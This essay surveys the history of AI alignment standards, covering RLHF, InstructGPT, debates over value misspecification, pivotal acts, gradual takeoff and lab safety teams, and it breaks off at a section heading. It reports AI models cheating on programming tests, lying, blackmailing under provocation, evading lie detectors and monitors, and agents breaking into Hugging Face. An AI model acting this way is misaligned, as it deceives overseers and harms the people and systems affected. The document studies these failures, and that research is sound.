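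A deep learning model also has code, but the same code could run an honest model or a deceptive one. The difference is in the learned numbers, and none of them is a statement of the model's goal.

Developers do write down, or at least train, a score for reinforcement learning to raise, but that score is part of the training process. Another researcher pointed out that reward changes a system without necessarily becoming its goal, and Christiano agreed. Training produces a system that gets a lot of reward in situations like those it trained on, but the system need not be trying to get reward. So even a perfect theorem about the score would not establish what the model will pursue in new situations.

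Proofs of the old kind went out of use for a good reason. They had to start from a statement of the system's goal, and nobody could supply one for a large network. Developers could still measure behaviour, so they did, but that doesn't show that measuring behaviour is enough.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares argued that testing an AI is not enough without a theory of how it thinks. He wrote that AI used to be a science whose practitioners wanted a working theory of cognition, but that most of the field had given up that ambition in order to train enormous networks. He compared testing an AI to testing Bob, a candidate for dictator, by first making him mock dictator of his town. Bob's neighbours can still beat him up or take the job away, so his good conduct is little evidence of what he will do once he can order the army to intimidate parliament.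 Predicting that requires a theory of how Bob's mind works, and the theory has to be right the first time. Even a theory with an extraordinary record of correct predictions can fail in new conditions. An engineer who relied on Newton's mechanics to send a payload to a very distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss.

Defenders of prosaic methods answer that deep learning lets researchers try a technique on a small network and then on larger ones, and that if it works at every size, they have some reason to expect it to work at the next. This argument is reasonable as long as people can tell at each size whether the technique has worked. It fails if, at some size, the system makes plans that nobody can evaluate or a failure leaves nobody able to try again.

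### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, was a partial answer to the problem Christiano had described in 2016. It replaces the easily calculated score with a prediction of what people would prefer. It works like this:

1. The system produces several attempts at a task, and a person says which is better.
2. Researchers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices.
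3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original system so that its attempts score well with the reward model.

Researchers can repeat the cycle, collecting fresh comparisons as the system's behaviour changes.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this on simulated robots and Atari video games. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or said they could not compare them. The reward model gave a number to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is:

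P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives each one's chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, since people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

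The first tests used tasks that already had a written score, which was hidden from the system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them and matched ordinary training on some, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. The people who made the comparisons were mostly contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task.

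The researchers then trained behaviours that nobody had written a score for. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but anyone can recognise one, so people could now teach tasks like this through comparisons without specifying exactly what they wanted.

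The same paper reports a failure that resembles the older warnings. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true score. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training generally prevented this, because people could see the odd behaviour and rate it lower.

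Christiano and colleagues therefore showed that human judgement could replace a written goal at a modest price. They estimated that the human labour for 5,000 Atari comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Some of their evidence is weak, since each result with real human feedback comes from a single run. More importantly for alignment, a person could always see within two seconds whether the robot was doing what they wanted. The robot could not deliberately mislead anyone, and it had no plans too complicated for a contractor to follow.

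### InstructGPT

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues including Christiano and Leike, applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. When asked in French to write a story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced more instructions for writing stories.

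To make InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some sent in by OpenAI's customers. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly, using another 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

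The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The prompts came from customers whose data had not been used in training. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Ngo describes the larger model in the first comparison as already trained on examples of good answers, but in the paper it is the original GPT-3. That comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the examples and the rankings, and cannot show how much reinforcement learning added by itself.

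The method needed little extra computing, as Christiano had wanted, with the largest InstructGPT taking less than 2% of the computing that had gone into training GPT-3. At first the new model did worse on some standard language tests, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. They worried that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax, a milder version of Christiano's worry about cheats.

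InstructGPT also followed some kinds of instruction that were rare in its training, including questions about computer code and requests in languages other than English. When asked in French for a story about a frog, for example, it wrote one. This is evidence of generalisation, although the researchers chose the examples and did not measure the effect.

Other results were mixed. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the text provided, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%). When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when asked to be toxic, it was much more so. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. RLHF can also train a bias in people's feedback into the model. InstructGPT tended to hedge when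 a question had a clear answer, and the researchers suspected this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility, which the reward model then picked up.

Ouyang and colleagues measured how well a model satisfied a particular group of contractors on ordinary requests. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the researchers did not claim that the contractors, OpenAI's customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences. They also conceded that work on current systems does not address problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

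Christiano had described one of those problems in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse everything they don't understand and give up much of what the AI could do for them. RLHF doesn't solve this problem, because a person who can't tell a good design from a dangerous one can't give useful feedback. The InstructGPT researchers saw RLHF as a building block for methods that might address it, not as the solution.

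### Whether language models refuted the old worry

Many people thought that models trained this way had refuted a famous argument. In Yudkowsky's parable, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. The wisher also wanted her to be safe but hadn't said so, and the list of such unstated conditions is very long. Soares used a similar example in his 2017 talk, from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom obeys until the room floods.

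GPT-4 does not behave like the genie or the broom. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment is easier than they used to. He distinguished between an AI that understands what people value, but might lie about it or keep quiet, and a function that people can consult to learn how good an outcome is. He argued that GPT-4 was on the way to providing that function about as well as an average person could, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answer. But he thought MIRI had expected it to be hard both to write the function and to get an AI to care about it, and that writing it now looked much easier.

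Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model people accurately, including what they would approve of. He said the hard part was always shaping what the AI prefers. He argued that the complexity of wishes matters because getting all of that detail into the AI's preferences is harder than getting something simple into them. Soares took the same view of moral questions, writing in his essay on AI as a science that answering them well mostly shows that an AI can predict what people would say or would like to hear.

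MIRI's older writings partly support both sides. Its technical agenda supports Yudkowsky. It warned that an AI clever enough to work out what its makers intended might still not want it, just as people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not give up contraception. But in his 2017 talk, Soares listed two critical pieces of work: designing a good way for an AI to learn values, and connecting its decisions to those values. So Barnett was right that the first was once a worry in its own right.

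Rob Bensinger of MIRI also conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 did before it could match people at general science. The order matters because an AI's makers may be able to use its grasp of human values to set its goals if it gains that grasp while still weak, but not if it gains it only when it is already too powerful to correct.

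Barnett's critics asked how a language model's knowledge of what is good would get a powerful AI to act on it. One pointed out that a program that asks GPT-4 what is good can be very short, but so can one that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers, and neither makes a powerful AI follow the advice. Another commenter replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, while a language model could be part of the system's own thinking. A third suggested making a system think out loud in text that people can read. This turned out to be practical, and OpenAI has used chains of thought to look for bad intentions, although finding them doesn't give a system good intentions.

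One defender of MIRI replied that deep learning was a huge setback for alignment because it is so opaque, while language models were a small gain because they might make readable sentences central to an AI's thinking. Barnett's supporters could reasonably ask what would count as evidence that a model only predicts people's preferences, and does not share them, if it follows their wishes in almost every test. If nothing would, MIRI has no better evidence for its doubt than the optimists have for their confidence.

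Vojta Kovarik, who mostly sided with Yudkowsky, gave the most useful answer in the discussion. He accepted that current language models do care about our preferences, but asked whether powerful AIs would care robustly and without competing goals, even in new situations and when people push the system much harder towards some result. This turns a dispute about what is really inside GPT-4 into one about generalisation, which experiments can begin to address.

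A year later, Barnett regretted some of his wording and put the point more simply. Around 2015, many people on the forum LessWrong imagined that programmers would give an AI a fixed goal, perhaps written in Python or C++, and that it would pursue that goal literally, to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually do what the user meant. This claim is hard to deny for the models he was discussing, but it does not weaken Yudkowsky's main concern.

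### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Opinion has since moved towards Barnett on whether models understand values. Transformer reports that in 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating whether AI could ever understand human values. A leading system of the time, AlphaGo Zero, had learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it was unclear how to teach such a system what people care about. Language models instead start by learning from human writing. Garriga-Alonso, who left alignment work because he expects current methods to suffice, says this gives them a fairly innate understanding of human values. Anthropic relies on that understanding when it trains Claude with a written constitution, because a model can't apply principles about being helpful and harmless unless it knows what those words mean.

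Some people now argue that a model that understands human values is also more likely to care about them. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, current models must grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not aim their motives directly at it, and the example of contraception may therefore be a poor guide to AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from human text. This is only partly reassuring, because human motives include ambition and resentment.

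There is also evidence that understanding right and wrong is not enough to make a model behave well. Researchers trying to provoke bad behaviour have got models to blackmail, deceive and cheat. Their experiments are meant to find failures, so they show that models can do these things but not how often they do. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 took place outside the laboratory, and the agents that broke in could presumably have explained why breaking into another company's computers is wrong. This makes it harder to infer that a model cares about doing right from the fact that it knows what is right.

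Researchers who have seen encouraging results still expect trouble later. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of using AI to help oversee other AI had worked better than he expected, but that with models far beyond human ability, "lots of stuff starts breaking down". Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Amodei thinks problems become particularly likely as systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they gain many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they are doing.

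### What the evidence could rightly change

The success of language models is a good reason to drop the old requirement that people write down human values in full before anyone can safely build advanced AI. People can instead refer to values that a model has already learned, and the model will usually understand them. Even if Barnett's reading of history is wrong, this part of the problem looks easier than it did in 2004, when Yudkowsky called specifying safe goals the hard part of Friendly AI.

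Deep learning also gave researchers good reason to accept evidence other than proof, because a neural network has no written goal to prove anything about. Proof is also no longer the main point of disagreement. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky said that he was not asking for "provable" alignment or for AIs with exactly human values. He would have accepted a powerful AI that carried out one pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thought that current techniques were on course to produce an AI almost certain to kill everyone.

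None of the experiments helps determine how sure people need to be before they build something they can't correct. An 85% preference rate measures how often contractors preferred one answer to another, and provides almost no evidence about rare disasters. Even a developer who runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, and only in situations like the ones tested. Nobody can yet run the most important tests, in which a system cleverer than its overseers has a real chance to misbehave without being caught.

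InstructGPT met half of the standard Christiano had set himself by making a model more obedient with little loss in performance. It could not show that the method would still work for systems far more capable than the people giving feedback. Companies still had commercial reasons to adopt it, since customers prefer a model that does what they ask. Kovarik said in 2023 that he would become more optimistic if developers could make language models whose guardrails nobody can bypass with prompts, even without extra filters on inputs and outputs.

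## The pivotal act, and what replaced it

Test results are more reassuring if people would survive a failure the tests missed, because they could then find the cause and try again. MIRI based its standard on the assumption that people would not get a second chance, because of how it expected advanced AI to arrive.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of that story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI that is good at AI research could improve itself, the improved version could do the same, and the transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it might take only days or weeks. The faster the transition, the less likely a second project is to be going through it at the same time. The leading project might then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. If it used that lead to suppress its rivals, it would create a singleton,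 Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

A singleton could be good for people, but if an AI with bad goals ran it, nobody could correct the AI. Its goals therefore had to be right before it began gaining power. The most ambitious plan was to build a fully benevolent AI and let it act on its own judgement, for example by carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Bostrom used the term "Sovereign" for an AI that pursues long-term goals independently.

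### From running the world to doing one task

By March 2016 MIRI was becoming interested in a less ambitious kind of AI. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed an AI that carries out short-term goals set by its users, which Bostrom had called a Genie. If its users told it to paint all cars pink, it should do that and stop, without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars.

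Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the alignment wiki where Yudkowsky did much of his writing in those years, gives several reasons why such an AI might be easier to make safe. It can check with its users before and during a task. It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could. Explaining to an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients is hard, but it may be easier than explaining everything that people value. The page estimates that these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". But the AI's users will be tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it.

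An AI that does one task and stops is useful only if that task, called the pivotal act, removes the danger from everyone else's AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, first written in 2015, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The original wording also covered disasters, but by late 2021 researchers were using the term only for good events, and the page now does too.

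The definition is strict on purpose, because Yudkowsky feared that researchers would otherwise take money meant for preventing extinction and write papers about driverless lorries and unemployment, which they know they can finish. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a lethal one. An event that raised the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either, because AI development would go on as before.

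One of the page's examples is an AI that scans fifty researchers' brains and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. In one month each copy would have more than 800 years to work on alignment. The copies might still fail, but they would no longer be racing anyone. Other candidates include making people far more intelligent and preventing hostile superintelligences from arising.

So the plan postponed full alignment rather than abandoning it. A later post, *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, criticizes the use of the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. In the discussion below the post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that even a six-year delay would be enough if someone had a second plan that needed six years. He added that the acts Yudkowsky had proposed were meant to give people as much time as they needed, including enough to align a Sovereign.

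### The act that is easiest to align

Arbital's *Minimality principle*, which Yudkowsky last edited in October 2017, says that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that will stop the next ones from destroying the world six months later. The least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan looks gentler. For example, if it is dangerous for an AI to search every field of knowledge for ways to reach a goal, its designers should confine most searches to one field and require the AI to get permission for the rest.

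In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that no weak pivotal act exists, which limits how safe the act can be. He reasoned that stopping every other AGI project takes a great deal of power, and that an AI with that much power is not safe just because it is limited. If a weak act were enough, people could do it now without AI. His example of a strong enough act was burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He wrote that having GPT-4 post well-argued science on Twitter would be "cool" but would not prevent Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

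The pivotal act therefore narrowed the standard. The AI had to finish one job without killing everybody, but no longer had to share humanity's values or look after the future. It would still be the first AI powerful enough to kill everybody, so its makers could not have learned from an earlier failure at that level. The standard was still demanding, even though Yudkowsky was willing to accept almost a 50% chance of more than a billion deaths. Soares thought that anyone who could get the risk from so powerful an AI below half would already have solved most of the problem, and could easily reduce the risk much further.

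Christiano doubted that the narrower goal made the problem much easier. In a discussion on Arbital, he imagined an AI that only occasionally asks a person for instructions and otherwise predicts what the person would say. He argued that this AI would be catastrophic only if it predicted badly or if an AI that always asked would also be catastrophic. He thought it would be easy to predict that people won't order their own deaths. An AI that had to ask a real person about every decision would be at "an incredible disadvantage", which his own standard did not allow.

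Yudkowsky replied that a powerful search might find a proposal that people would approve by mistake and that would kill them. He thought a Sovereign would probably be much harder to build than a cautious AI that takes orders. But he also took seriously the possibility that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do any specified thing at all, so that full benevolence would be only 1% harder. In that case, settling for a single task would give up most of what people had hoped for from Friendly AI and save very little work.

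### Critch's case against planning one

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticised the plan in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first lab to build AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction unless people align it very carefully, and that if other projects are allowed to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he did not accept that the first lab should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. He argued that a lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and that it can show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate AI.

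Critch also argued that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. The lab would have to hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would not want to work with them, and as the staff grew they would start to suspect each other of disloyalty. If the lab got hold of a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Rivals would hear about the plan from employees who changed jobs, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to develop the technology first.

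He did not object to shutting down dangerous AI. He wanted humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he did not want AGI developers to plan that destruction.

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed an alternative. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed part of it. Critch thought a process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because it would not constantly alarm everyone else. He did not predict that humanity would manage the necessary coordination.

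### What Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied

Commenting on Critch's second post, Yudkowsky asked what violence Critch had in mind against countries that refused to have their computers monitored, and who would control the forces that used it. Yudkowsky had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vaguer. Another commenter asked what such a system would do if it was in the United States and concluded that a rogue AI was running in China or Russia.

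Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would work, because his point was about who should build it. But Yudkowsky's questions are fair, because several states sharing the work would still need to coerce unwilling states.

Bensinger objected that Critch had conflated two meanings of "safer". When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a lab that renounces pivotal acts may reduce its own chance of destroying the world while raising the overall chance that the world is destroyed. Bensinger expected somebody's AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process came first. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want the idea of pivotal acts to become shameful, because a lab that had never been able to discuss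 one would have to improvise if humanity turned out to need it. He also suggested gentler acts, such as running fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor the world's AGI projects and intervene locally.

A reader of Critch's first post commented that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", which may be the main disagreement. On this reading, people who favour unilateral acts know the drawbacks but have given up on persuading institutions such as the UN. Later events partly support both sides. In 2023, language models led influential outsiders to take the risk seriously, as Critch had predicted, and senators and the heads of AI companies began to discuss extinction in public. But those outsiders did not stop anyone from building AGI, and his opponents had doubted that they would.

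Bensinger also argued with a critic who thought the concept of a pivotal act was misleading. The critic said a SWAT team bursting into the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but nuclear power plants get most of their safety from the many layers of defence engineers build to keep failures from spreading. Bensinger answered that people can't tell from a rule of thumb about complex systems whether their situation is an exception. The critic attributed much of their dispute to different views on whether AI would change the world smoothly or in a sudden jump, which is partly an empirical question.

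### The evidence for gradual progress

In a 2018 essay on how fast AI would take off, Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that does something extraordinary, someone will probably build one that does it slightly worse, and people will already be using that one. Such a takeoff is gradual only compared with Bostrom's days or weeks, since world output takes about 23 years to double at 3% growth a year.

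Christiano's forecast is still unresolved, because world output has not yet doubled within any four-year or one-year period. But AI models have improved in the way his argument requires, through many versions from several companies. If that continues, no project will get a decisive lead from a single advance, and bad behaviour should show up first in models too weak to do much harm.

According to Transformer, the expectation that alignment has to work the first time has been fading for this reason. Garriga-Alonso argues that no new model will give its owner a decisive advantage, because new models need enormous amounts of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress so far has been extremely smooth. Leike says Anthropic can develop its safeguards step by step along with its models.

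Leike also gives examples of failures that developers could learn from. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that it wasn't obvious whether models would stay aligned through a large increase in reinforcement learning, which might have made them deceptive and given them goals of their own. Some early results were worrying, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tests and OpenAI's o3 lying a lot. But these failures were visible and the world survived them, and Leike now thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable. Researchers also deliberately create "model organisms", models that misbehave, to study the behaviour and see which remedies work.

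Garriga-Alonso gives his own evidence in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an essay from late 2025. He cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave (2025), who trained a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. The detector kept working throughout training, even though they did not update it to stop the model from learning to get around it. He also thinks models cheat for reward much less than the old theory implied, and less with each release. He concludes that developers can probably use each aligned model to help align the next.

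### Failures that leave no second try

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it and can still act on it. Both become harder as AI becomes more capable than its overseers. A system might fail in ways that nobody recognises, or its first serious failure might be to take control. Even if each version of a model is only slightly better at evading its overseers than the last, the consequences can change abruptly, because people stay in charge after an attempt that almost works but may lose control after one that succeeds.

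Garriga-Alonso considers this the biggest objection to his view. He answers that current models are also too weak to hide a plot in their chains of thought, and nobody has found them plotting to take over the world. He asks why they would suddenly start. This is reasonable evidence about today's models, but weaker evidence about models that can reason without writing everything down or that have learned which thoughts developers penalise.

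Iteration could make that problem worse. Developers adjust a model until they stop seeing bad behaviour, which may remove the behaviour or only the signs of it. Either way, the next tests look better. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's stress-testing of alignment, values model organisms because they let researchers iterate. But he told Transformer that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how current methods will cope. Leike and Greenblatt also expect overseeing such systems to be harder. So the people who have gained most from iteration don't claim that it has been tested on systems smarter than people, where Yudkowsky expects it to fail.

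OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after Garriga-Alonso wrote his essay. People survived it and OpenAI tightened its rules, which is how learning from mistakes is supposed to work. But the break-in also showed that a leading company had not learned enough from years of smaller failures to prevent a serious one.

### From one critical moment to many years

The pivotal act gave alignment a clear end point. One group would align one AI well enough for one task, and afterwards the world would be out of immediate danger. If nobody performs such an act, the danger has no clear end. Many companies keep releasing more capable systems, and all of these systems have to stay safe enough for years.

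Each system has to do less under this standard, but the standard isn't necessarily easier to meet. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each run an independent 1% risk per year of an irrecoverable failure. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the chance of getting through ten years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Each developer could truthfully report a 99% chance of avoiding such a failure each year, even though the world had about a 63% chance of suffering one within the decade. The world can avoid such a high total risk only if the yearly risk falls quickly as people learn, or if something eventually ends the dangerous period.

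Estimates of risk now often depend on how the whole world behaves. Greenblatt, for example, thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if there were political will for international coordination and large investments in safety. No single lab can provide that. A lab can show that its next model is safe enough to release, but this much smaller claim doesn't settle who will deal with a reckless competitor, a question the pivotal act did answer, though in a frightening way.

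### Why the idea lost ground

The evidence of gradual progress is a good reason to drop part of the old standard. The need for a single perfect attempt rested on a forecast that one project would suddenly pull far ahead, and so far none has. Christiano was not an outsider, since he worked at OpenAI when he published his forecast of gradual progress, but events could have contradicted it. Garriga-Alonso had no AI model to sell. Neither has shown that mistakes will be as easy to recover from in the last step, past human ability, as in the earlier ones.

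Companies also had institutional reasons to avoid the idea. No company could tell investors, customers or the police that it intended to destroy its competitors' computers, and a government that announced such a plan would be threatening other countries. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would be nervous about employing people willing to do this, since one of them might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

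These pressures better explain why companies never adopted the plan than they explain any change of mind. In April 2022, before ChatGPT and before most regulation of advanced AI, Critch wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have such a plan. His evidence came partly from conversations with the groups, and a lab that did have one would have good reason to deny it. Some of the institutional reasons against the plan are also reasons to doubt it would work. If planning a pivotal act makes rivals more reckless, the plan is less likely to keep people safe, whatever its effect on the company's reputation.

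MIRI was slower to give up on labs carrying out a pivotal act. After *AGI Ruin* appeared in 2022, a MIRI employee still recommended that frontier groups aim for whichever sufficient act would be easiest to align an AI to perform. Another participant in the discussion objected that such an act takes excellent judgement, and that people who choose to push AI forward have already shown poor judgement. MIRI later called for an international halt, which is closer to that objection than to the employee's advice.

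Yudkowsky and Soares still defended the first-try assumption in their 2025 book, and Transformer reported in 2026 that Yudkowsky doubts there will be enough time to iterate before AGI. But they now want governments to stop the race rather than a lab to win it. They have kept part of the original idea, since they hope people with enhanced intelligence will solve alignment during the halt. Arbital has long listed making people much more intelligent as a possible pivotal act, and one that does not require aligning a superintelligence first.

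## Safety teams inside OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

While MIRI hoped that a careful group would build the first AGI, many other alignment researchers took jobs at the companies trying to build it. There they could study the largest models and influence how developers trained them. They also came to depend on those companies for salaries, colleagues and often shares.

This could have lowered the standard for alignment in at least three ways. Researchers who produce visible results may last longer in the field than those who attempt something harder. Executives may adopt whichever view of safety lets them keep building. Researchers may also persuade themselves that the world needs the work their employer wants.

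### How the teams began

Dario Amodei was the lead author of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) credits it with turning the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical research agenda. The 2016 paper covered five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (getting a high score in a way nobody intended), scalable oversight (supervising a system when people can't check everything it does), safe exploration while a system learns, and reliability when conditions differ from training. Engineers could study all five on systems they already had. But listing problems doesn't set a standard for how completely anyone must solve them before building something more powerful.

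John Schulman, a co-author of the paper, had been at OpenAI from the beginning but worked mainly on reinforcement learning. Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team, and Christiano arrived in 2017. At DeepMind, which Google owns, co-founder Shane Legg set up a technical AGI safety team and a separate, secretive team that tried to build AGI. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, recalls in *What just happened?* that some colleagues called the AGI-building team the "danger team". Both teams had trouble recruiting because few people at DeepMind took AGI seriously.

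Around 2018, researchers at the two companies proposed three related methods of scalable oversight. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts for several AIs to answer, and a new AI learns to imitate the combined result. In Geoffrey Irving's debate, two AIs argue against each other and a person judges. Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling uses AIs trained on easier tasks to help people evaluate harder ones. All three were meant for systems that people could not judge unaided, so the researchers kept Christiano's demanding standard. But Ngo points out that their engineering work was mostly on RLHF, which relied on people being able to judge a system's outputs.

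In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI the same year, and Irving had already made the opposite move. All three companies now had people who had joined the field to prevent a catastrophe and were building large language models.

One commenter on LessWrong guesses that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at the leading AI companies. That figure depends on whom the commenter considers talented, but a plain headcount would also require a judgment about whether to include the staff who stop chatbots from producing pornography or offensive remarks. The commenter worries that the companies' incentives now heavily influence how hard the field thinks alignment is. The commenter might have preferred several existing fields to think about AI in their own ways, even with worse tools, because one group of employers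 could not have swayed them all so easily.

### Who stays in the field

*The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), by the independent researcher John Wentworth, describes how a field can drift towards easy problems. In its example, Alice and Bob enter alignment research at the same time. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check its answer. She learns why this is hard, realises correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him, even though it is very hard to measure whether he has improved humanity's chances.

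To see how strong this effect can be, suppose 100 people enter the field. Half choose hard problems and half choose tractable ones, where people can make steady progress. Each year, 30% of those working on hard problems stay, compared with 80% of those working on tractable ones.

| Years since entry | Working on hard problems | Working on tractable problems | Share on tractable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
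| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 15 | 40 | 73% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 32 | 88% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 25.6 | 95% |

After three years, about 1 person still works on hard problems and 26 on tractable ones, though nobody has changed their mind about which matter more. If another 100 people arrived every year, the share of the field working on tractable problems would level off at about 78%. Newcomers would be evenly split, but nearly all of the experienced people who might hire them or review their grant applications would work on tractable problems.

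This result does not assume that anyone made a mistake, and it would be the same if the tractable problems were exactly the right ones to work on.

 Wentworth himself allows for that possibility.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to Ngo with an example from his own group. At a retreat in early 2023, they discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down intermediate reasoning. They published none of it, because it would have helped people build more powerful AI. Kulveit says researchers get almost no credit for steps they don't take. He thinks that if the group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known, but instead it struggled to keep people and raise money. Its funding improved in 2026, though he doesn't think this changes the argument.

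Grant-makers and universities also reward visible output, so companies did not create the pressure to produce it. But companies can strengthen that pressure, because they have the money to hire productive people and the models that make those people more productive. Roytburg and Miller report that safety researchers often treat alignment as a property to verify with benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

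### Whether it is wrong to choose tractable problems

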